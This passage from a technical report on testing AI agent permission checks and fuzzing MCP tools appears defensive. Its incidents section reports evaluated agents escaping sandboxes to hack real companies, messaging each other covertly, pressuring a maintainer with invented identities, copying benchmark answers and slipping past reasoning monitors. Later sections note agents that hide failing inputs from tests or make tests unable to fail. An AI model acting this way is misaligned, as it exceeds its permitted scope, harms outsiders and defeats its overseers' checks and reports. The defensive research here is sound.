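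Ananto and colleagues cite these events as a reason to run fuzzers in a sandbox. Their sandbox gave each fuzzer a read-only view of the system and a private temporary folder, which also kept parallel runs from interfering with each other. A read-only disk won't prevent all four kinds of damage. Protecting other terminal sessions requires limiting which processes a run can reach, and containing runaway programs requires a cap on how many processes a run can start.

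Some of this damage is also what the evaluator is looking for. For example, a tool that deletes files outside its workspace has a fault worth reporting, so the environment has to let the deletion happen somewhere harmless.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

A fuzzer sends a tool strange arguments only to test it, but a capable model with a difficult task may search for a way around anything blocking it from the answer. In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real systems.

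All the tests concerned cybersecurity. Most were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden string. In most cases the evaluators had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents had permission to attack, but only certain systems.

| Who ran the test | Models involved | Internet access | What the agents did outside |
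|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An unreleased research model; GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked, apart from an internal package service | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | Four Claude models | Open by mistake | Broke into outside organisations' systems |
| Irregular, for OpenAI | OpenAI models | Open by mistake | Broke into a real website |
| Irregular, for Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Open by mistake | Broke into another company's systems |
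| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Claude Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol | Open on purpose | Took 19 unsanctioned actions |
| Frontier Security | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Open by mistake | Copied the test's answers |

Agents had to get past a network block only in OpenAI's own tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

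OpenAI blames both the models and its own safeguards. Training had reinforced some forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages. OpenAI was not running its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

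A team had already seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a package service outage in July did not know what the agents had been doing there. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations, and agents were online again by July 8.

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, all in environments that belonged to Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had been told that everything around it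 was simulated.

Anthropic later revised that judgement, and now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation and that the models were reckless in pursuing the task. It also found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

Its best evidence comes from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing what the model could see. Stronger signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its actions, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs one at a time, were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from real systems. These experiments deserve more weight than the model's stated beliefs, on which the first report relied. They also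 weaken that report's encouraging finding that an internal research model had stopped once it realised its target was real, because that model carried on in most reruns.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a little-known real domain, and the environment had internet access. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

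Anthropic's account is harder to fit to a single scenario because it describes a different fictional exercise for each of its first three incidents. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. That incident did not begin with a shared company name. The companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the model received the target's name and internal addresses, but no instruction to attack the real domain. Anthropic says no prompt stated which systems were in scope or restricted where Claude could look. Both statements could be true, because giving an agent one address does not forbid it from trying others.

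Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about the models. Irregular sees nothing notable about any particular model in the name-clash incident, since the real site was poorly secured and most frontier models could easily exploit it. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 4.7 reckless in the same incident because its reasoning had identified the company as real.

The other two customers, OpenAI and Meta, blame the set-up. In a post of August 4, OpenAI (2026) attributes its case to a misconfigured environment and the name clash. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta was still investigating at the time, according to Shepparton News. Meta's statement said that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity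 Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

AISI, a UK government body, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

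Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and 43 of the runs. The other two actions came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. These figures are not reliable failure rates for the two models because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online.

AISI names several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible without going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI did not monitor the evaluation live. The behaviour began on July 25, and a general security alert revealed it on July 28. AISI stopped the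 runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

The Kimi K3 case was milder. The security firm Frontier Security ran the test on Moonshot's model. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model found an open internet connection and copied the benchmark's published answers without attacking anyone. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* quotes Frontier's chief executive, who acknowledged a leak in the sandbox but also blamed the model's lack of guardrails. Callahan reports that AISI, whose Inspect software Frontier had used to build the environment, blamed Frontier's configuration. Either way, the score no longer measured the model's skill, so poor containment can ruin a result even when nobody outside is harmed.

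### What evaluators now do differently

Since August, Anthropic has asked outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model itself, and the evaluator should verify the configuration before every evaluation. That check would probably have caught the open connections at Irregular. Frontier Security also recommends blocking all connections except a short list. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access.

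Each permitted connection still becomes part of the boundary, as OpenAI's package service showed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network controls so that one compromised service can't open a route to the internet. But Irregular argues that some threats can't be simulated faithfully without internet access, because real attackers use it. Before running evaluations that need access, Anthropic wants to establish whether it can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its stated scope.

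Disposable environments, such as GrantBox's container, keep one run's damage from affecting the next, but only if the damage is inside the environment. In AISI's evaluation, agents found material that others had left on a public website, and in OpenAI's, agents communicated through a shared service that outlasted individual runs. Resetting each agent's sandbox would not have removed the material or the service.

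Anthropic recommends keeping the keys to the model's API outside the test environment. For tools that require a login, an evaluator can supply dummy credentials that open only a test account filled with invented data. With dummy credentials, more of the tools in ToFu's runs might have got past their login checks, and a leaked credential would have exposed nothing of value. Dummy credentials don't protect outsiders, however. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used working credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet.

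Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be false. Evaluators should confirm that each task has a solution within its scope. The unsolved tasks at OpenAI and the faulty prompts at AISI suggest that agents are more likely to leave the intended environment when they can't find a legitimate answer.

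Finally, a person or an automated system has to be able to stop a run. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, a classifier blocks a suspected escape before the tool call executes, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitors page staff about the most serious alerts, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

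Monitors that read a model's reasoning can make the same mistake as the model. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour. Irregular notes another difficulty: legitimate actions in a hacking exercise look suspicious to most monitoring software. The running example is easier to monitor because its agent has no legitimate reason to use the network. A simple rule can end the run at the first attempted connection, regardless of the model's reasoning.

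## Testing permission rules against stated properties

Testing the code that applies permission rules requires few of those precautions. This code takes a policy and a tool call and returns a decision to allow, deny or ask. An evaluator can run it without a model or any tools, so a wrong decision does no harm. The code also suits property-based testing because its decisions are repeatable.

### From a random policy to a regression test

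A property-based test starts with a generator, a small program that makes random inputs of the required kind. For a permission checker, each input is a policy paired with a tool call. The tester then states the property. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

X is the set of possible inputs, and f(x) is the program's output for input x. The condition pre(x) selects the inputs that the property covers, and P is what must then be true of the input and output. Suppose the property is that a rule naming one tool overrides a rule covering every tool. Then pre(x) holds when the policy contains both rules and the call uses the named tool, and P requires the program to return the specific rule's decision. There are usually too many inputs to check them all, so a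 testing framework draws a sample. Hypothesis, a Python framework, draws 100 inputs per test by default.

Now suppose the checker wrongly applies the first rule that matches. One random policy has four rules, in this order: ask before reading, allow every tool, allow searching, deny editing. When the call is an edit, the checker allows it under the second rule, and the test fails.

The framework then shrinks the failing input by removing one rule at a time and rerunning the test. The test still fails without the rules about reading and searching, so the framework leaves them out. Without the rule that allows every tool, the checker correctly denies the edit, so the framework restores that rule. It also keeps the rule about editing, because the property doesn't apply without it. With only two rules left, the fault is easy to see. Frameworks shrink text and numbers similarly, by trying shorter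 text and smaller numbers until none of the changes they try still produces a failure. The result is usually small, though not always the smallest possible.

Finally, the tester saves the shrunk case as a regression test, which runs after every later change to the code. Without this test, if the fault returned, catching it would depend on the random search finding it again. *Why the security suite uses property tests* describes this routine at Extra CODEOWNERS, a project that applies ownership rules to changes on GitHub. Its developers write the regression test before they fix the code. Their properties define the expected security result, such as that renaming a file preserves the ownership requirements of both the old and the new path, much like the rename condition in the running example's folder check.

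Extra CODEOWNERS generates up to 50 cases per property on a developer's machine, 250 for each proposed change and 2,000 in a weekly run. If one case in a thousand would expose a fault and the cases are independent, 50 cases will find it about 5% of the time, 250 about 22% and 2,000 about 86%.

### Clash's ten properties

Clash, a tool that enforces permission policies for coding agents, has a public suite of ten property-based tests. In version 0.5.2, the generator builds policies of one to four rules. Each rule names one of six tools and sets its permission to allow, deny or ask, and the policy has a default for calls that match no rule. Several properties involve a clean-up step that merges duplicate rules and sorts the rest so that more specific rules come first.

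| Property | Possible cases |
|---|---|
| The same policy and call always give the same decision | Many (random policies) |
| If no rule matches, the policy's default applies | 3 |
| After clean-up, a rule naming a tool beats a wildcard rule, which covers every tool | 54 |
| Of two equally specific rules that match, the first wins | 54 |
| Two functions that evaluate a policy agree with each other | Many (random policies) |
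| A policy with no rules returns its default | 3 |
| A wildcard matches any tool name | 18 |
| A negated wildcard matches nothing | 6 |
| An exact name ranks as more specific than a text pattern, and a text pattern as more specific than a wildcard | 7 |
| Cleaning up a policy twice gives the same decisions as cleaning it up once | Many (random policies) |

Seven of the ten properties have 54 possible cases or fewer, so an ordinary loop could check every case and random generation adds nothing. The other three draw from about 333,000 possible policies, but they check only consistency, so a broken checker that allowed every call would pass all three. The properties that specify the correct decision would catch that checker, but they use policies with at most two rules.

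The wildcard test is also narrower than its description. According to a comment in the code, the specific rule wins regardless of rule order, but the test always puts the wildcard first. A faulty clean-up step that only reversed the two rules would pass. In 18 of the 54 cases, both rules give the same decision, so the test can't show which one won.

### Two properties in the running example

Suppose the user of the running example writes two rules and a default:

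- File-editing tool: allow.
- Shell tool, if the program is Git: allow.
- Anything else: deny.

The property about defaults covers a call to a web-fetching tool. Neither rule matches the call, so the checker must deny it. If the checker allowed unmatched calls by default, the agent would have network access that the policy doesn't grant.

Later the user gets tired of denials and adds two rules: one at the top that allows every tool, and one at the bottom that denies web fetching. After clean-up, the specific rule should win, so the agent should still have no web access. But according to Clash's documentation for version 0.6.1, rules run in the order they appear, with no automatic sorting. If so, the allow rule matches first and the denial never applies, so the same file could produce a breach after an upgrade.

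A worse problem is that the revised policy's rule allowing every tool also covers the shell, so an ordinary deletion command now goes through. None of the ten properties would catch this, because the checker has correctly applied rules that no longer match the policy the user intended.

### Commands that the generator never makes

The suite builds each shell command by picking one to three words from a list of seven program names and joining them with spaces. That gives 399 possible commands, none of which contains a command separator, a quotation mark, an option or a file path. Because the suite never generates compound commands, it could not have found a fault like the one behind the dispute over Claude Code's deny rules.

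Some of the 399 are still interesting. The list includes "git" and "rm", which together form Git's command for deleting a file. But every rule in the tests depends only on the tool's name, so the text of a command never affects a decision. Adding separators to the generator would therefore change nothing by itself. The suite would also need rules about commands and a property defining what should happen when one part of a command is allowed and another is denied.

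According to Clash's documentation for version 0.5.1, command rules apply only to the top-level command. Only the sandbox restricts the programs that command starts, by limiting their access to files and the network. The property tests define no sandbox, although a policy template in version 0.5.2 relies on one when it allows the tools for reading and searching files. This doesn't show that version 0.5.2 mishandles compound commands, but the test suite would pass even if it did.

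The code editor Zed checks every part of a compound command, as Claude Code now does. Its permission code, in *tool_permissions.rs*, also ignores all allow rules if it can't parse the command. Both properties are general, but many of the tests for them are single hand-written examples. One test records a false alarm as the expected result, with Zed denying a command that only prints the text of a forbidden deletion.

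Hand-written examples cover only the cases somebody thought of. A generator can produce others, but only within the range its author defined. A passing test therefore supports a property only for the kinds of command the generator produces, even if the property is worded as a claim about every command.

### Cedar: random testing against a formal model

The developers of Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), put far more work into their generators. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by certain users on certain resources, and may add conditions. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

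*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote Cedar's main components twice, first as about 15,700 lines of production Rust and again as a much simpler model of about 1,700 lines in Lean, a programming language whose software can check mathematical proofs. They proved that in the model a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, that Cedar denies a request unless some permit policy applies, and that the order of the policies makes no difference. A test for that last property would fail on Clash, where order is supposed to matter, so evaluators can't simply copy properties from one policy engine to another.

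The proofs cover only the model. To check that the production code matches it, the developers generate random policies, data and requests, run them through both the model and the production code, and compare the answers. This method is called differential random testing. The model serves as the oracle, so nobody has to work out the right decision for each case in advance. Where no model exists, as with the parser that reads policies, the developers test properties of the production code directly. Disselkoen and colleagues report that this testing found 21 bugs, and that the developers found four more while working on proofs.

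| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Compare decisions with the model, using one policy with conditions | 6 |
| Compare decisions with the model, using several policies without conditions | 0 |
| Compare the validator with its model | 4 |
| Print a policy, parse it and check that it is unchanged | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| Feed random bytes to the parser | 0 |
| Run policies that the validator accepted and look for type errors | 3 |

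All six disagreements about decisions came from the contents of conditions, such as the length of a string or the format of an internet address, and not from the way Cedar combines permit and forbid policies. Cedar is only one engine, and its developers had thought hard about precedence, but this suggests that Clash's suite concentrates on the easier part by testing how rules combine. In one case the model was wrong and the production code was right, so a disagreement shows only that at least one of them needs correcting.

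Bugs in the validator can lead Cedar to allow actions that a policy's author meant to block. The validator is supposed to check in advance that a policy can't cause a type error, such as using a field that doesn't exist. If a policy does cause one while Cedar is deciding a request, Cedar ignores that policy. When that policy was the only one forbidding the action, Cedar may allow it.

### What Cedar's generators cost and what they missed

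If a generator makes policies and requests independently, most policies refer to users or fields that don't exist, and the tests mainly exercise error handling. Cedar's main generator therefore first makes a schema, which lists the kinds of user, resource and action, then data that fits the schema, and finally policies and requests that use the data. The developers also built a looser generator to exercise error handling. They hoped that feedback about which code each run reached would steer the looser generator towards well-formed conditions, so that they could drop the stricter one, but it didn't.

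Even the stricter generator produced many conditions that were of little use for testing. Disselkoen and colleagues found that 35.5% of its conditions were simply "true" or "false", and they added another generator that cut the figure to 9.7% for Boolean expressions.

They also list nine bugs that the testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generators never produced or were very unlikely to produce. Three more needed a malformed policy or schema, which the generators didn't systematically produce, and the last three were in functions that no test called. One of the nine was in the operation that checks whether somebody belongs to a group, which permission policies depend on heavily. Comparing the code with a formal model did not expose this bug because no test input triggered it.

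Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026), in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, show why a generator can be inadequate even if it can produce every valid input. Their example generator makes whole numbers by stopping at 0 half the time and otherwise adding 1 to the result of another attempt. It can produce any number n, with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, but the chance of one above 30 is 1/2³¹, or about one in two billion. AWS's Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, says Cedar's differential testing runs about 100 million cases a night. If each case used one number from the example generator, a number above 30 would appear about once every three weeks.

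Writing a good generator takes a lot of work. According to Ng and colleagues, Cedar's developers needed about six months to write a working draft of about 5,400 lines, and made 152 further changes over the next 41 months. The researchers tried to avoid that work by deriving a generator automatically from the rules for a valid policy. Claude Opus 5.0 translated Cedar's validator into 159 logical relations, and a tool then derived the generator code from them in under a minute.

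They could also prove statements about how often the derived generator makes certain inputs. For example, at least 27% of its schemas contain more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, if its settings allow such schemas. Such proofs address the problem that Clash's suite illustrates by setting a minimum on how often interesting cases come up. Somebody still has to decide which cases are interesting, and Ng and colleagues took theirs from changes that Cedar's developers had repeatedly made by hand.

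### A tested engine inside an agent system

AWS now offers a service that uses Cedar to control agents' tool calls, announced on March 3 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call and its arguments against Cedar policies and denies any call that no policy permits.

Cedar's testing is a good reason to trust the gateway's decision about a given policy and call, but it can't show that the policy is the right one. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the separate method AWS uses for that, which translates policies into logical formulas and reasons about every possible request instead of a sample. It can find a policy that always permits an action, or one that never permits anything, such as a policy that requires a customer to be both a gold and a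 platinum member. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, adding a condition to an exception looks stricter but lets more orders through.

An analysis like that would probably flag the rule in the running example that allows every tool. It wouldn't catch a permitted Git command that deletes files, because the deletion happens inside the tool, after the engine allows the command. The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so an evaluator has to test separately whether the agent can reach a tool by another route.

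### Models that write the tests

Most teams that write permission rules don't have months to work on testing, as Cedar's developers did. A language model can write the property, the generator and the oracle for them. Researchers have tested how well models do this on ordinary software, but none of the three studies below tested an agent's permission rules.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent on Claude Code that reads Python code and its documentation, proposes properties, and writes and runs Hypothesis tests for them. When a test fails, the agent revises the test if it decides the test was wrong, and otherwise writes a bug report. With Claude Opus 4.1, the agent examined 933 modules in 100 Python packages and produced 984 reports.

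*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what such agents miss. The researchers planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and grouped them into 100 problems. An agent finds a bug if it writes a test that fails with the bug present and passes when only that bug is removed. Naziri and colleagues ran the agent that Maaz and colleagues had built, mainly with Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including databases and compilers.

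| | Maaz and colleagues | Jing and colleagues | Naziri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | 100 Python packages | 365 planted bugs | Ten programs of five kinds |
| Main result | 28 of 50 reviewed reports valid | 42.1% to 83.4% of bugs found, depending on the model | 109 of 180 filed reports confirmed, 3 rejected |
| Model costs | $5.56 per report | About $0.48 per attempt | About $2.20 per feature tested |

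### How many of the findings are real

The shares of valid findings in these studies are hard to compare because the researchers measured them at different stages. Naziri and colleagues first checked 30 unsorted test failures and judged 9 to be real. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. For their main bug hunt, a model discarded false alarms and merged duplicates, and the researchers then read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. Maintainers confirmed 109 of the 180 reports, rejected 3 and had not yet answered 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had also been reported by other people.

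Maaz and colleagues measured their 56% between these stages, after their agent had judged its own failures but before any person had. The rate for the full set of reports is probably lower, because they drew the sample from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. Ranking did help, since 18 of the 21 reports with a perfect score were valid. But even people found it difficult to decide what counts as a bug. Before discussing their disagreements, the two reviewers agreed only modestly more often than chance.

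That makes the cost per valid bug look lower than it is. Maaz and colleagues put it at $9.93, which covers only the model. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a later round in which three experts reviewed the most serious candidates, at an average of an hour per bug. At almost any wage, an hour of an expert's time costs more than the model did.

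### What the models' tests miss

In *PBT-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 83.4% of the planted bugs, the most of any model, when the prompt told it to write property-based tests. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% with the same prompt but only 39.3% when asked to write a failing test, because it tended to stop after exposing one bug. Asking a model to find "a breach" might well have the same effect. The researchers deliberately made the benchmark hard by dropping problems that two of the models solved completely, and more recent models may do better.

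Jing and colleagues also examined 160 failed attempts with the property-testing prompt. In 31% of them, the test discarded the inputs that would have exposed the bug. For example, one test for a bug involving duplicate values discarded every case with two equal values. In another 31%, the generator's range was too narrow to produce inputs that would trigger the bug. In both situations, the test can miss the bug and pass even if the property is correct, as with Clash's compound commands.

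An agent can also narrow a test after finding a failure. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent reported a failure in the machine-learning library PyTorch but left the inputs that caused it out of its final test. They recommend keeping the agent's reports along with its tests and recording which inputs it excluded. In tests of a permission checker, this record would show whether the agent had dropped compound commands because they caused too many failures.

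Maaz and colleagues saw a test that could not fail because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent reviewed its own work, it noticed the problem, removed the wrapper and found a bug. A more reliable safeguard is to plant a known fault in the checker and confirm that the test fails, which is essentially how PBT-Bench scores tests.

### Where the properties come from

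Naziri and colleagues traced 78% of the properties in the agent's tests to documentation and 14% to code. Such properties catch errors that a crash detector would miss. Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results and 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. Permission breaches, like wrong results, usually happen without a crash.

Some documented behaviour is hard to check because the program doesn't reveal it. The manual for the scheduling program cronie explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it read a given line. Because cronie allows only 1,000 settings, the agent wrote 1,000, added the line it wanted to test and checked for an error, which would show that cronie had read the line as a setting. A permission checker is easier to test if it reports which rule it applied as well as its decision.

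Documentation can also mislead a model about what the developers intended. Maaz and colleagues' agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intentional, because the function can use an older calendar. The dispute over Claude Code's deny rules was similarly about what the developers intended.

A model could derive from Claude Code's documentation that deny rules take priority over allow rules, and write a reasonable test for that property. But the user in the running example has to supply the property that no file should be deleted, even by a Git command that the rules allow, because it isn't in the documentation.

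## Fuzzing the arguments that tools accept

A permission rule can allow the right tool and still let the agent reach the wrong files, because the effect also depends on how the tool's code handles its arguments. Anthropic's official MCP server for Git once had this kind of fault. As *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, users could restrict the server to one repository (one project and its Git history), but versions before 2025.12.17 did not properly check the path in each call against that restriction, so a call could operate on files elsewhere on the disk. In the running example, even a faultless permission checker would have approved that call if a rule allowed the Git tool.

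To find such faults, an evaluator can send a tool many different arguments and watch what it does with them.

### Why random bytes fail

Tool calls are usually written in JSON, a strict text format. Suppose a file-reading tool takes a path and a maximum number of lines. A fuzzer that alters the text of a call at random will usually break a bracket, misspell an argument's name or put a letter in the number. The server then rejects the call before the tool's own code runs, so the evaluator has tested only the server's handling of malformed requests.

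*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) reports that running American Fuzzy Lop on an agent tool for several hours produced no input that resembled realistic use by an agent. The problem also occurs outside agents. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes ordinary mutation as largely ineffective on programs that read binary protocols or specialised file formats.

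*Exposed by Design* (2026) sends malformed messages to MCP servers on the public internet and reports any server that replies with internal details, such as file paths, instead of a standard error. This tests how the server handles messages, not what its tools can reach.

A fuzzer can get past the server's format checks by treating the tool's input schema as a grammar. For the file-reading tool, the grammar would define a call as a path and a line count, where the path is any string and the line count is any whole number. A generator that follows these rules can hold the line count at 20 while it tries thousands of paths. Each call is valid, and when one causes a problem, the evaluator knows to look at the path.

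ToFu, the MCP server fuzzer whose runs damaged the test machine, combines this approach with ordinary mutation. Its fuzzing engine alters bytes, and a decoder turns them into arguments that fit the schema. The decoder also fills in nested lists and objects, and picks from the allowed values where the schema restricts them.

The schema alone is too loose a grammar for generating useful test arguments. It defines a path only as a string, and most random strings don't trigger interesting behavior. A useful generator must also encode what each argument means.

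### Few published generators for agents

Grammar-based generation is common in ordinary software testing. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system for finding software vulnerabilities, describes input formats in a language based on JSON Schema, partly because language models can write that language easily. MCP tools also use JSON Schema. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) extends grammars to whole exchanges of messages between programs. Its generator could reach more code and find more bugs than AFLNet, a mutation-based fuzzer.

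Published generators for agents' tool calls and shell commands seem to be rare. Shell commands are the harder case because the schema describes a command as one string, even though it is a small program with its own grammar. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested the permission checkers of eight coding agents on 420 commands built from combinations of grammar rules and 3,000 made by mutation, among other sets, and ran every command in an isolated container to see what it did. Under a read-only policy, 405 of the grammar-built commands had a forbidden effect, and the checkers allowed between 1.5% and 55.8% of those. *ParseGap* gives little detail about the grammar, and Li is withholding the inputs that expose unpatched faults, so other evaluators can't easily repeat the test yet.

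### How ToFu builds its tests

Ananto and colleagues assume that any valid argument could come from an attacker. They showed in six agent frameworks that someone who influences what a model reads can dictate a tool call's exact arguments. ToFu therefore calls the tools directly and tests whether each one enforces its own limits.

Fuzzing a tool's arguments begins with the name, description and input schema that the server gives to models. A database query and a web address may both be strings, and usually only the description or the argument's name distinguishes them. The description may also imply a limit that the schema leaves out. If it calls an argument a "file within the workspace", the tool should refuse any path outside it.

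ToFu has a library of 74 security checks, most of them based on CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Each check specifies which arguments it applies to, which hostile values to try, what property must hold, and what evidence would show a violation. The path check, for example, applies to arguments with names such as "path" or "file" and tries values that lead out of the permitted folder. The property is that every file the tool opens lies inside that folder, and the evidence is a record of the files it opened. The evaluator sets the permitted folder in ToFu's configuration, so in the running example it could be the project folder.

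A language model, GPT-4.1 in the main evaluation, reads the description and selects the relevant checks, on average three per tool. Eleven checks run on every call, and another 35 run whenever relevant evidence appears, such as a record of an opened file. The other 27 in use run only if the model selects them, and one check in the library never runs.

For many of the selected checks, the model also writes a rule for how the tool should handle a hostile value. The rule may require an error or allow a harmless fallback, such as an empty list. It may also allow the tool to accept the value if the tool is meant to extract data from arbitrary text.

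The model also writes the seeds, about 11 calls per tool. It adapts hostile values from a prepared bank to the tool's schema. If a tool takes documents, the model can call small programs that create valid PDFs, spreadsheets or archives. It did this for 119 tools.

Atheris, a greybox fuzzer for Python, then fuzzes each tool starting from the seeds, for 60 seconds per tool in the main evaluation. For JavaScript servers, ToFu collects coverage from the JavaScript engine and passes it to Atheris.

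### Observed effects and accepted inputs

ToFu has two oracles for deciding whether a call did anything wrong.

One check monitors what the tool does. ToFu places 21 tracers on the Python functions that programs use for sensitive operations, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a network. When the tool opens a file, the tracer records the path, and the check resolves it and compares it with the permitted folder, as in the running example. A read outside the folder counts as a violation even if the tool finishes normally.

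The tracers work only inside Python programs. The other oracle needs no access to the tool's code, because it asks whether the tool accepted an input that it should have rejected:

V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x), E)

V(x) is true when a check flags the input x as hostile. T(x) is the tool's response to x, and E is any side effect ToFu recorded. If the input was hostile and the tool did not reject it, ToFu reports a candidate bug, subject to the rule the model wrote for that tool.

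Ananto and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that takes a web address and returns a screenshot of the page. The tool is written in JavaScript, so the tracers can't follow its code, and it checks only that its input has the form of an address. Because the tool is described as capturing webpages, the model selected eight checks and required an error for each. ToFu then supplied an address that pointed to a file on the server's disk. The tool reported success and returned a screenshot of the file's contents.

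Acceptance is weaker evidence than an observed effect, since a tool can report success without doing anything harmful. ToFu's main evaluation produced 508 candidate bugs. For 326 of them, ToFu detected either a dangerous operation or hostile text passed unaltered into the output. For the other 182, the only evidence was that the tool under test accepted the argument.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026) gets stronger evidence for one kind of fault, forbidden file reads. Its scanner looks in tool schemas for arguments that appear to be paths, then checks whether a server's replies contain canary data from files planted outside the permitted area. A match is good evidence even without tracers in the server.

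### Why a model selects the checks but never judges the result

A language model is good at selecting a check because that means interpreting ordinary language. A short piece of code can judge the result more reliably by comparing recorded evidence with a defined property. It always returns the same verdict for the same evidence, and anyone who disputes a finding can read the code. It's also fast. ToFu makes a median of about 43 tool calls per second, which wouldn't be practical if a model had to judge each one.

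A model judge can also mistake a tool's intended behavior for an exploit. In one of Ananto and colleagues' comparisons, another system's judge reported an exploit when a script-running tool ran a script.

The model doesn't give the verdict, but it still influences it through the rules it writes. If a rule wrongly allows a tool to accept any input, the check that uses the rule can't report anything for that tool, and the result looks clean. If a rule wrongly requires an error, ToFu reports normal behaviour as a bug. An evaluator should therefore read the model's rules before trusting a result, which is much less work than reading thousands of test runs.

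### From 508 candidates to 253 bugs

Ananto and colleagues started with 13,875 records of MCP servers. They dropped duplicates, little-used projects and servers in languages that ToFu doesn't support, which left 1,404 servers with at least one tool they could identify. Of those, only the 273 mentioned earlier returned a successful call.

The 508 candidates came from 147 servers. The researchers reproduced each one and read the code to work out what the tool was for. They rejected 103 as harmless. They also merged 152 duplicates, because one fault can affect several tools and trigger several checks. In one WordPress server, 13 candidates came from a single bug. That left 253 confirmed bugs, affecting 343 tools in 118 servers.

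| Class of bug | Confirmed | What goes wrong | Reach beyond the tool's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool repeats the caller's text without neutralising any code in it | No |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reads or writes a file outside its folder | Yes |
| Log injection | 58 | Line breaks in an argument can forge entries in a log | No |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool connects to an address it should refuse, such as one on a private network | Yes |
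| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool reads a sensitive file and sends its contents out | Yes |
| Command injection | 3 | Text in an argument runs as a command | Yes |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool doesn't clean up after a call | No |

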